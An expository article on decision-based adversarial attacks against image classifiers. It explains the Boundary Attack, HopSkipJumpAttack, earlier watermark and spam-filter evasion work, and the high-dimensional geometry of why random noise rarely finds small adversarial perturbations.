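# Decision-based adversarial attacks: finding adversarial inputs from yes-or-no answers

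## What the attacker sees and what the attacker wants

A decision-based adversarial attack, or hard-label attack, finds a small change to an input that alters the output of a machine-learning classifier. The attacker sees only the classifier's final decisions. They submit an input, read the decision, change the input and submit it again. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, treated these attacks as a separate category and published the Boundary Attack, by their account the first that worked against deep neural networks on natural photographs. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, published a method that submits far fewer inputs than the Boundary Attack.

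Security researchers care about such attacks because a deployed system usually returns only a decision. The attacks are also relevant to a broader claim about search, that making variations and keeping any progress reaches points that independent random guesses would practically never hit. How strongly the attacks support that claim depends on what information the attacker has.

A classifier is a function that takes a list of $d$ numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. A 224 × 224 pixel colour image, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. We can picture the image as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions, each with its own label. Most neural networks compute a score for every possible label, which can be read as a probability, and return the label with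 the highest score.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's decision. Brendel and colleagues give the example of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. It may correctly label a photograph "tiger cat", then label it "bus" after the right slight change to the pixel values. People often cannot see the difference. Suppose the cat photograph is the original input and consists of the 150,528 numbers above. The attacker wants another list of 150,528 numbers that is as close as possible to the original but that the network does not label "tiger cat".

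### The task as an optimisation problem

Write $x^\star$ for the original input and $x'$ for a candidate. Let $\phi(x')$ be 1 if the classifier gives $x'$ a label the attacker wants, and −1 otherwise. Chen and colleagues then state the task as

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x', x^\star) \quad \text{such that} \quad \phi(x') = 1,$$

where $d(x', x^\star)$ is the distance between the two inputs. The points with $\phi(x') = 1$ make up the adversarial region, and the surface that separates them from the rest of the space is the decision boundary. The smallest distance at which the decision changes is the nearest adversarial distance, $r$. The best solution lies on the boundary, because from any point deeper inside the region the attacker could move a little closer to the cat and still get the wanted answer.

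The attacker sees only $\phi$, which is the sign of a more informative number. In the cat example, this number is the highest score of any other label minus the score of "tiger cat". Knowing it would tell the attacker how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, but the sign is the same for every failed attempt, however close.

The attacker's goal determines which labels count as success. In an untargeted attack, any label except "tiger cat" will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one, say "bus". Every "bus" point would also count as a success in the untargeted attack, so the nearest targeted example can never be closer than the nearest untargeted one. Brendel and colleagues point out that the attacker can use any yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the original label has dropped out of the classifier's top five, or whether a speech recogniser makes more than a certain number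 of word errors. The new decision need not be wrong by human standards. They do assume that the attacker already has one point in the adversarial region, however far from the original. This is usually easy to arrange, because any photograph that the classifier labels "bus" can start the targeted attack, and for the untargeted attack one can draw images of random pixels until one gets a label other than "tiger cat". The attacker then tries to shrink the perturbation while keeping it adversarial.

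The attacker has two kinds of information. The first comes from querying the model, and each query yields one bit, a yes or no on whether the decision is one the attacker wants. (A label drawn from a thousand possibilities could in principle carry up to ten bits, but the formal problem uses only the yes or no.) The second is the distance between any candidate and the original, which the attacker can compute exactly without a query because it has both images.

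The attacker needs both the distance to the original cat image and the model's yes-or-no answer. Distance alone is no guide, since it is smallest at the unaltered image, where the answer is no, and the answer alone gives no reason to prefer one success to another. With both, the attacker can rank any two successes by distance and keep the closer one. Failures stay unranked, because a failed candidate's distance from the cat image doesn't show how far it is from the adversarial region. A search can retain progress only if it has a graded measure of progress. In these attacks the attacker supplies that measure, and the model's output only shows whether a candidate succeeds. Someone guessing a password also gets one bit per attempt but has no such measure, and so has no progress to retain.

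The simplest way to use the two together is a binary search. The bus photograph gets a yes and the cat photograph gets a no, so the decision flips somewhere on the straight line of blends between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends get different answers, and repeats. Twenty queries locate a crossing to within about a millionth of the line's length. But the image at that crossing may still be a plain mixture of bus and cat. To do better, the attacker has to leave the line and search the full 150,528-dimensional space of images.

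### Measuring the size of a change

This literature mostly uses two measures of distance. The L2 size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x^\star_i)^2}$, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any one coordinate, $\max_i |x'_i - x^\star_i|$. The two measures can rank perturbations differently. If the attacker changes every number in the cat photograph by 1, the L-infinity size is 1 and the L2 size is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. If the attacker instead changes a single number from 0 to 255, both sizes are 255, so this perturbation is smaller than the first by L2 but much larger by L-infinity.

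An attack built for one measure does not necessarily do well on the other. Chen and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack was formulated only for L2, which they list as one of its limits. Units also differ between papers, and many rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which turns the 388 above into about 1.5.

### How much access the attacker has

An attacker with full access to the network's structure and weights can compute gradients. A gradient lists how fast a score rises or falls as each of the image's 150,528 pixel values changes, so the attacker learns from one computation which way to change each value. Attacks that use this access are called white-box attacks.

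In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the scores and uses them to estimate the gradient. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, queries the model, and checks whether the score of "tiger cat" has dropped a little, then repeats this for other pixels or for random combinations of pixels.

An attacker who sees only decisions can't estimate slopes by nudging the original input. If the classifier labels an image "tiger cat", it will give the same label after almost any small change, such as a nudge to one pixel value, and identical answers carry no information about slopes. Small changes produce a mixture of answers only next to the decision boundary, so the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack both operate there.

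An attacker can get around the restriction by training a substitute model to behave like the target and computing gradients on it. This relies on the empirical finding that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios for examples crafted on several substitutes at once. They treat transfer attacks as a separate category because the attacker normally needs information about the training data, while Chen and colleagues classify them as decision-based. The narrower definition, which excludes transfer attacks, is more helpful here because an attack that gets most of its information from a substitute is poor evidence of what an attacker can do with yes-or-no answers.

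### Why queries are the cost that matters

A decision-based attack always has some adversarial input, so the useful measure of success is how small the perturbation is after a given number of queries. Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for limiting queries. Google's image-recognition service at the time accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so an attack that used 100,000 queries on one image would take nearly an hour. Public platforms also charge for each query, and an operator may treat many nearly identical images as a sign of fraud and block the sender. Computation on the attacker's own machine, including every distance calculation, matters little by comparison.

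### Attacks before 2017

The oldest work with this structure comes from digital watermarking. A watermark is an invisible mark added to an image with a secret key, and the detector reports only whether the mark is present or absent. Someone who wants to remove the mark while damaging the image as little as possible faces the formal problem above, with "absent" as the wanted decision. Kalker, Linnartz and Van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, studied how to work out the mark from the detector. In an "oracle attack", the attacker modifies a marked image until the detector no longer finds the mark. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) matches these attacks to black-box attacks on classifiers.

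*SurFree* (2020), a paper on decision-based attacks, says that watermarking papers from 1997 onwards already contained all the components of present-day attacks, including binary searching for the boundary and estimating the gradient at a point on it. It calls HopSkipJumpAttack very similar to the older Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. If that is right, the attacks of 2017 and 2019 were new mainly because they targeted machine-learning models instead of watermark detectors.

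A second line of work began with spam filters. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game and computed the spammer's "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through. Brendel and colleagues list this among earlier decision-based attacks, which seems a mistake because Dalvi and colleagues assume the spammer knows the filter completely.

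*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that assumption. Its attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, assigns a penalty to every change, and can make yes-or-no queries to the filter. The paper studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. For features that vary continuously, the attacker finds a point next to the boundary and then searches along each feature in turn to see how far it must move before the decision flips. The attacker can use these distances to work out the relative weights, and then compute an evasion with nearly the lowest total penalty.

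For features that are merely present or absent, such as words in an email, Lowd and Meek used a method much closer to retained progress. The attacker starts from the legitimate email, treats it as a heavily altered version of the ideal spam message, and undoes the alterations one at a time, restoring an alteration only if the filter blocks the result. The attacker also tries replacing two alterations with one new one. When no step of either kind gets past the filter, the message provably has at most twice the minimum number of alterations, provided that the filter is linear and every alteration counts equally. The procedure tries the possible steps systematically rather than at random, and the version they tested also recorded failed changes to avoid repeating them.

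Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the typical result came within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, which made up 16% of runs against one type of filter and 28% against the other. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 for a vocabulary of 1,000 words to 261,000 for one of 23,000 words.

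In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to classifiers with two regions, one of which is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. They showed that the attacker can find a good point on the boundary without mapping the boundary. Their simplest method measures the size of a change by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The points within a given L1 distance of the original form a body with $2d$ corners, each of which changes a single coordinate. If the blocked region is convex and the filter blocks every corner, it must also block everything between them, so the closest input that evades the filter lies further out. If one corner passes, the attacker has an evasion closer to the original than before. The attacker repeats this test in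 a binary search over the distance.

For L2 distance Nelson and colleagues proved a much gloomier result. When the blocked region is convex, any algorithm that guarantees a perturbation within a factor $1+\epsilon$ of the smallest needs, in the worst case, at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(d-2)/2}$$

queries. For an input as long as the cat photograph, and an attacker content with twice the smallest perturbation, that comes to roughly $10^{9403}$. The theorem does not forbid an attack from finding small L2 perturbations on an actual network, whose boundary may be far kinder than the worst case. It does mean that yes-or-no answers cannot in general certify that no much smaller perturbation exists, even when the region is known to be convex.

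The early guarantees depend on the shape of the regions, so they did not carry over to deep networks on photographs. With a linear classifier, or a standard watermark detector that correlates the image with a secret pattern and applies a threshold, weights measured at one point of the boundary hold everywhere. A deep network's boundary can curve, and nobody has grounds to assume that the "tiger cat" region is convex. One round of Lowd and Meek's line searches on the cat photograph would also take about three million queries, at twenty per coordinate.

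Substitute models had not solved this problem by 2017 either. Brendel and colleagues recount that training substitutes on synthetic inputs labelled by the target had worked for handwritten digits, where images within a class look much alike, but that nobody had shown it scaled to more varied photographs. Attackers of deep networks were left with naive methods, such as moving in a random direction until the decision changed. These methods produced plainly visible perturbations, orders of magnitude larger than those of the other attacks.

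## Why independent random noise almost never finds a small adversarial change

Moving in a random direction until the decision changes produces large perturbations because almost every direction is nearly parallel to the decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) illustrates this with a toy problem. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Vertical-line images also have a small amount $a$ added to the brightness of every pixel, and horizontal-line images have $a$ subtracted. A linear classifier that weights every pixel equally can label all these images correctly while ignoring the line.

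Suppose the images have 100 × 100 pixels and $a$ is 0.001, on a scale where the line has brightness 1. The pixel values of a vertical-line image then add up to 10 more than the threshold. An attacker who knows how the classifier works darkens every pixel by 0.001. The 10,000 changes add up to 10 and flip the label, yet the L2 size of the perturbation is only 0.1. Without that knowledge, an attacker might toss a coin for each pixel and brighten or darken it by 0.001. This perturbation has the same L2 size, but its changes mostly cancel, so the total typically moves by about 0.1 instead of 10. Random changes would have to be 100 times larger to flip the label, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

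### The flat-boundary model

The same factor appears for any flat boundary. Let $n$ be the unit normal to the boundary, pointing into the adversarial region, and let $r$ be the distance from the original input to the boundary. A perturbation of length $t$ in the unit direction $u$ crosses the boundary when $t\,(u \cdot n) \ge r$. Here $u \cdot n$ is the alignment $c$, the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal.

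For a random direction, $c$ is tiny. The squares of the $d$ components of $u$ add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The component along the normal is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and half the time it points away from the boundary. For the cat photograph, with $d = 150{,}528$, that size is about 1/388, so random noise has to be about $388\,r$ long to have a fair chance of crossing, and the chance at exactly that length is 16%.

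The chance of crossing falls sharply as the noise gets shorter. In high dimensions $c$ follows almost exactly a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Noise $k$ times as long as $r$ crosses only if $c$ is at least $1/k$, which is $\sqrt{d}/k$ standard deviations above the average. For the cat photograph and noise ten times as long as $r$, $c$ must be at least 38.8 standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of about $10^{-330}$.

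Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove an upper bound with a short geometric argument. They draw points uniformly from a ball of radius $kr$ around the original. (Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so this hardly differs from drawing noise of fixed length.) The points beyond the boundary form a cap of the ball. That cap fits inside half of a smaller ball, with radius $\sqrt{k^2-1}\,r$, centred on the boundary point nearest the original. Comparing the two volumes gives

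$$P(\text{noise crosses}) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{k^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For any fixed $k$, this shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. It stops shrinking only if $k$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, the same factor as in the toy problem. The table gives the chance per draw on a flat boundary for the cat photograph and for a much smaller 32 × 32 pixel image.

| Noise length | 32 × 32 colour image ($d = 3{,}072$) | 224 × 224 colour image ($d = 150{,}528$) |
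|---|---|---|
| $2r$ | $10^{-194}$ | $10^{-9406}$ |
| $5r$ | $10^{-29}$ | $10^{-1337}$ |
| $10r$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-330}$ |
| $50r$ | 13% | $4 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| $100r$ | 29% | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

For the larger image, the figure for $2r$ is nearly the inverse of the worst-case query bound of Nelson and colleagues. Both numbers depend on the size of the small cap that a flat cut removes from a high-dimensional sphere.

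Trying more random directions helps very little. Suppose the attacker tries $N$ random directions, follows each until the decision changes, and keeps the shortest perturbation. The best alignment among the $N$ directions grows only as about $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$. For the cat photograph, a thousand directions would typically reduce the perturbation to $120\,r$, a million to $80\,r$, and a billion to $64\,r$. At twenty queries per direction and 1,800 queries a minute, the billion directions would take 21 years.

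The results so far measure size in L2. For L-infinity, the gap depends on the normal as well as on $d$. If each coordinate may change by at most $\eta$, the best attack changes every coordinate by $\eta$ in the direction that helps, which moves the input $\eta \sum_i |n_i|$ towards the boundary. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only $\eta$, so they are worse by a factor of $\sum_i |n_i|$, which can lie anywhere between 1 and $\sqrt{d}$. If the decision depends on a single pixel value, random changes work half the time. If it depends about equally on all of them, as in the toy problem, the factor is again $\sqrt{d}$.

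### Searching inside a random subspace

High dimension alone does not make a small adversarial change hard to find. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows this by studying an attacker between the informed one and the random one. This attacker picks $m$ random directions and can combine them in any way, so its perturbations lie in a random $m$-dimensional subspace. It then finds the smallest perturbation in the subspace that changes the decision, with length $r_S$.

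With $m = 1$ the attacker has one random line to move along, and with $m = d$ the whole space. In between, the part of the boundary normal that lies inside the subspace has squared length of about $m/d$, because the subspace captures $m$ of the $d$ equally typical components. The best direction inside the subspace therefore has alignment of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, and $r_S$ is about $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$. For a linear classifier with $L$ labels, Fawzi and colleagues prove that

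$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r \;\le\; r_S \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;r$$

with probability above $1 - 2(L+1)\delta$, where

$$\zeta_1 = \left(1 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \tfrac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \left(\max\left(\tfrac{1}{e}\delta^{2/m},\; 1-\sqrt{2(1-\delta^{2/m})}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

The two constants depend on $m$ and on the chosen failure parameter $\delta$, but not on $d$. With $\delta = 0.05$, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $m$ reaches 250, so the estimate $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$ is then quite tight. For a single random line, the theorem only places $r_S$ between about 0.3 and 33 times $\sqrt{d}\,r$. Some of that width is unavoidable, since a random line can easily be almost parallel to the boundary. With 1,000 labels, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\delta$ is below 1/2,002, and this smaller $\delta$ widens the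 range further.

If the boundary is flat, a random subspace with 1% of the cat photograph's dimensions (about 1,505) contains an adversarial perturbation of length about $10\,r$. A random perturbation of the same length succeeds with probability $10^{-330}$. The subspace is chosen without any knowledge of the classifier, so the entire difference comes from searching inside it. Later attacks choose their subspaces more deliberately. The theorem assumes that the attacker finds the best point in the subspace, and it does not give the number of yes-or-no answers needed to find it.

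A deep network's boundary is not flat, so Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to boundaries that bend only slightly. They measure bending by fitting balls against the boundary. At each boundary point they take the largest ball that touches it there while staying entirely on one side, for each of the two sides. The curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary admits balls of any size and has curvature zero. The extended result requires

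$$\kappa\, r \;\le\; \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

and it then gives the same inequality as before with slightly wider constants, an extra factor of 0.875 on the left and 1.45 on the right. The condition applies to the boundary between the original label and each other label whose region comes reasonably near, with $r$ standing for the distance to that boundary. Sharp corners where three labels meet do not violate it.

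The factor $m/d$ comes from how far the perturbation moves sideways. To get $r$ closer to the boundary, the perturbation has to move about $\sqrt{d/m}\,r$ parallel to it, and over that distance a boundary of curvature $\kappa$ can drift from its tangent plane by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,(d/m)\,r^2$. Treating the boundary as flat is accurate only if this drift is small compared with $r$. For one random line on the cat photograph, every ball would need a radius of at least 750,000 times $r$ even if $\zeta_2$ were 1, and for a single line $\zeta_2$ is in the thousands or more.

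Because $\kappa$ is hard to compute for a deep network, Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction directly. They used white-box searches to find $r$ and $r_S$ for 1,000 images on each of four networks, then divided the average $r_S/r$ by $\sqrt{d/m}$, which would give 1 for a perfect match. For VGG-19 the result rose from 1.00 in the full space to 1.04 in subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, and the worst of the four networks reached 1.10. They also drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, which looked nearly straight except at the corners. This is good evidence that the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law holds on real networks down to subspaces of about 1,500 dimensions for photographs. Independent sampling depends on the case of a single random direction, for which they show only one example. In it, random noise that made a network label a cauliflower "artichoke" was plainly visible, while the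 smallest perturbation with the same effect was not.

### Large noise does cause errors

Independent noise has no trouble reaching the adversarial region when the attacker accepts a large perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), makes the connection exact for linear models. They add Gaussian noise, an independent normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate. Only the component along the boundary normal matters, and that component is itself normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the dimension. If a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies get a wrong label, then

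$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\mu$. For an error rate of 1% this point is −2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23.

The dimension still matters because the length of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. In three dimensions a typical noisy copy lies 0.17 from the original. For an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, it lies 5.54 away. An attacker who tries a few hundred such copies will very probably find an adversarial one, but it will be 24 times as far from the original as the nearest adversarial input. The chance of success therefore depends on the perturbation size. At 5.54, about one draw in a hundred is adversarial. At 0.46, twice the nearest distance, the probability per draw is the $10^{-194}$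 given in the table.

This relation also qualifies the conclusion Sutton and colleagues draw from their bound, that testing a classifier for adversarial weakness with random noise takes exponentially many samples. The conclusion holds if the noise is only a fixed number of times longer than $r$, but a tester who only wants to estimate $r$, the distance to the nearest adversarial input, can use longer noise. If the boundary is close to flat, a thousand draws at a length where about one in a hundred causes an error would estimate $r$ to within roughly 5%, even though none of the draws would find an adversarial input at a distance close to $r$.

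Ford and colleagues checked the relation on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1%, then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps. Most images lay close to the line that a linear model predicts. The model furthest from the line was a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, whose nearest errors were further away than its error rate in noise suggested. The relation did not hold at all for a handwritten-digit network trained in the same way, which had become more robust to small perturbations without getting any better under noise.

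One bound in the paper holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction $\mu < 1/2$ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, half the copies lie within 0.23 of the adversarial region, although they are 5.54 from the original. Many failed draws at this length therefore land close to an adversarial input, but the attacker cannot tell which.

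### What random noise does to trained networks

Sutton and colleagues tested the flat-boundary model experimentally. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They did the same for pairs of classes from Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and from a set of German traffic signs. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. They first attacked each correctly labelled image by computing the gradient once and moving in that direction until the decision changed. If the attack succeeded at some length $\epsilon$, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of four scales, with maximum lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times $\epsilon$. At each scale, they counted the image as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed the decision.

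| Share of attackable images that flipped | $2\epsilon$ | $5\epsilon$ | $10\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST, two classes | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| Traffic signs, two classes | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | virtually zero | virtually zero | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | virtually zero | virtually zero | 1.4% |

The figures for the smaller images are for test images and are medians over pairs of classes that are adjacent in the dataset's numbering. For CIFAR-10, these pairs make up nine of the 45 tasks, and they happen to be unusually easy for random noise. Across all 45 tasks, the share at $10\epsilon$ ranges from 4.7% to 58.8%, with a median of 29%.

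As expected from the geometry, noise does worse on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 dimensions, than on datasets with smaller images, and its success rate falls steeply as the noise gets smaller. When the noise is about as large as the adversarial perturbation, 2,000 random draws almost never find an adversarial input on any of the datasets.

The flat-boundary model greatly underestimates how many images random noise flips. With a flat boundary at distance $\epsilon$, 2,000 draws at ten times that distance would flip about 3 in 100,000 CIFAR-10 images, but Sutton and colleagues found that tens of thousands in 100,000 flipped. On ImageNet, the model predicts no flips, but between one and three in a hundred images flipped.

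### Why networks flip more often than the model predicts

Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how $\epsilon$ was measured. Sutton and colleagues measured it along one gradient direction, computed at the original image, and they note that this gives only an upper bound on $r$. They also tested lengths in steps of about 0.02, which sets a minimum $\epsilon$ even for images very close to the boundary. On several of their CIFAR-10 tasks, noise no longer than $\epsilon$ flipped a few images, up to 0.26% of the attackable test images. This could not happen if $\epsilon$ were the true nearest distance, so $\epsilon$ is sometimes too large.

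A modest overestimate is enough to change the prediction, because on a flat boundary the chance of a flip rises very quickly with the length of the noise. With 2,000 draws, a CIFAR-10 image has an even chance of flipping at least once when the noise is about $16r$ long. The CIFAR-10 row of the table would roughly fit a flat boundary if $\epsilon$ exceeded $r$ by a factor of 1.6 on 41% of the images, by 3.3 on 2.6% and by 8 on 0.2%. That spread seems plausible for an attack that computes the gradient only once.

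Two images that Sutton and colleagues describe in detail show the same pattern. At $10\epsilon$, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations changed the classification of a picture of a cat, and 4 changed that of an aeroplane. From those rates, the formula of Ford and colleagues gives a distance to the nearest error of about 0.61 for the cat and 0.20 for the aeroplane, whereas the gradient attack needed perturbations of size 1.94 and 0.39.

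An error in $r$ is a less plausible explanation for ImageNet. The even chance comes at about 114 times $r$, so the gradient attack would need to have overestimated the smallest adversarial change by a factor of 11 on one or two images in a hundred. That could have happened, and running a stronger attack on the same images would show whether it did. But curved boundaries could produce the same flips without that error.

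Suppose the "tiger cat" region were a ball of radius $R$, with the photograph a distance $r$ inside its surface. A random step is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre to the photograph, so by Pythagoras it takes the image further from the centre. A step of length $t$ leaves the ball once $t$ exceeds about $\sqrt{2Rr}$. If $R$ is 50 times $r$, this threshold is $10\,r$, and random noise slightly longer than that changes the decision almost every time. With a flat boundary, the probability would be $10^{-330}$. If the boundary curved the other way, so that the adversarial region were a small ball near the photograph, random noise would hit it even less often than it crosses a flat boundary.

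The measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest that the boundary does not usually bend strongly towards the original. If it did, their ratios would have fallen below 1 in the smaller subspaces, and on average none did. But an average over 1,000 images can easily hide a few in a hundred that behave differently, and that few would be enough to explain the ImageNet result. Noise at $10\epsilon$ is also a drastic change to a small picture. For the CIFAR-10 cat, it altered some values by as much as 1.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network received the out-of-range values unclipped. A flat approximation to the boundary near the photograph is little help in predicting what a network does that far away.

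## The Boundary Attack step by step

The Boundary Attack starts from an input that is already adversarial but far from the original. Each later point it keeps is also adversarial and slightly closer to the original. This avoids the problem with adding random noise to the original, which fails because a small perturbation almost never points in the right direction. Brendel and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier attacks worked the opposite way, starting at the original and looking for a way across the decision boundary.

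### How the attacker makes a proposal

The attacker starts from random pixels, drawn uniformly between 0 and 255, for an untargeted attack, or from the bus photograph for a targeted one. Let $x$ be the current point and $D = \|x - x^\star\|_2$ its distance from the original. Each proposal then takes four steps:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every coordinate, and rescale the whole list to length $\delta D$.
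2. Add it to $x$, then project the result onto the sphere around $x^\star$ that passes through $x$, so that the distance to the original is $D$ again. This is the sideways step.
3. Move straight towards $x^\star$ by $\epsilon D$. This is the inward step.
4. Query the model. If the new point is adversarial, it replaces $x$. If not, discard it and start again from the old $x$.

If a step would push a pixel value outside the range from 0 to 255, the attacker clips the value to that range. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the attacker queries only the finished proposal. The full version also queries the point reached by the sideways step and uses the answers to tune the step sizes.

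If $\eta$ stands for the whole move from the old point to the new one, the two step sizes are defined by

$$\|\eta\|_2 = \delta D, \qquad D - \|x + \eta - x^\star\|_2 = \epsilon D.$$

Ideally the attacker would pick $\eta$ at random from all moves that satisfy both conditions. That is hard to do in practice, so Brendel and colleagues use the recipe above. Apart from clipping, it satisfies the second condition exactly, and it satisfies the first approximately when $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are small. (Their pseudocode defines distance as squared length, but the first condition would then equate a length with a squared length. ARES, a software library that reimplements the attack, uses plain length.)

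Every proposal is closer to the original by construction, so the attacker only has to check whether it is still adversarial. Each success multiplies the distance by $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, halving the distance takes 69 successes.

Inward steps alone would achieve no more than a binary search along the line to the original. The attack uses sideways steps to search for places where the adversarial region comes closer to the original. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) picture the region as a cone in *Guessing Smart*. A lucky sideways step moves the point deeper into the cone, which makes room for the next inward step.

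### An example in two dimensions

In a two-dimensional example, the original is at (0, 0) and every point with a second coordinate of at least 2 is adversarial. The boundary is a horizontal line, and the nearest adversarial point is (0, 2), at distance 2. The attacker starts at (4, 3), at distance 5, with $\delta = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, both much larger than in practice.

In two dimensions, a sideways step can only go left or right around the circle. The left step moves a point $(a, b)$ to $(a - 0.2b,\; b + 0.2a)/\sqrt{1.04}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{1.04}$ puts the point back on the circle. The right step swaps the plus and minus signs. The inward step multiplies both coordinates by 0.9.

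| Proposal | From | After the sideways step | After the inward step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left) | (4, 3) | (3.33, 3.73) | (3.00, 3.35) | accepted, distance 4.50 |
| 2 (right) | (3.00, 3.35) | (3.60, 2.70) | (3.24, 2.43) | accepted, distance 4.05 |
| 3 (right) | (3.24, 2.43) | (3.65, 1.75) | not tried | rejected |
| 4 (left) | (3.24, 2.43) | (2.70, 3.02) | (2.43, 2.72) | accepted, distance 3.65 |
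| 5 (right) | (2.43, 2.72) | (2.92, 2.19) | (2.62, 1.97) | rejected |

Proposal 3 fails after the sideways step. Proposal 5 is still adversarial after the sideways step but ends 0.03 below the boundary after the inward one. If the attacker queries the model after each step, the five proposals take nine queries and shorten the perturbation from 5 to 3.65.

Proposal 2 turns the perturbation away from the best direction, reducing its alignment with the boundary normal from 0.75 to 0.60. The attacker still keeps the proposal because the new point is adversarial and closer to the original. Alignment can therefore get worse even as the distance shrinks. The attacker cannot measure alignment, since that would require knowing the boundary normal.

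After rejecting proposal 3, the attacker returns to (3.24, 2.43) and draws a new proposal. The next draw could go to the right again, because the attacker keeps no record of which directions failed.

### How the attacker tunes the step sizes

The attacker adjusts $\delta$ according to how often the sideways step alone keeps the point adversarial. If $x$ lies on a flat boundary, about half of these steps should succeed, because for every step that stays inside the adversarial region, the opposite step exits it. Brendel and colleagues therefore use the success rate to test whether the boundary is approximately flat over the length of a step. If far fewer than half succeed, the attacker reduces $\delta$. If about half or more succeed, the attacker increases it, since longer steps explore more.

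The share of successes can fall well below half even on a perfectly flat boundary, because the sphere is curved. Projecting back onto the sphere reduces the component of the perturbation along the boundary normal from $r$ to about $r(1 - \delta^2/2)$, so the random move has to make up about $r\delta^2/2$. The random move's own component along the normal has a standard deviation of about $\delta D\sqrt{(1-c^2)/d}$, where $c$ is the alignment. Since $r = cD$ for a point on a flat boundary, the share of sideways steps that stay adversarial is about

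$$\Phi\left(-\frac{c\,\delta\sqrt{d}}{2\sqrt{1-c^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the cat photograph with $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 42% at an alignment of 0.1, 13% at 0.5, and about 3 in 100,000 at 0.9. A low success rate is therefore not proof of a curved boundary. It does mean that the steps are too long to treat both the boundary and the sphere as flat, and the remedy is the same whichever of the two is to blame.

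The attacker adjusts $\epsilon$ according to the success rate of the inward step, which they try only if the sideways step has succeeded. How far inward a point can go depends on the angle between the boundary and the line to the original. When the boundary is parallel to the sphere around the original, any inward step leaves the adversarial region. So $\epsilon$ has to shrink as the attack approaches a nearest point, and Brendel and colleagues regard the attack as converged when $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

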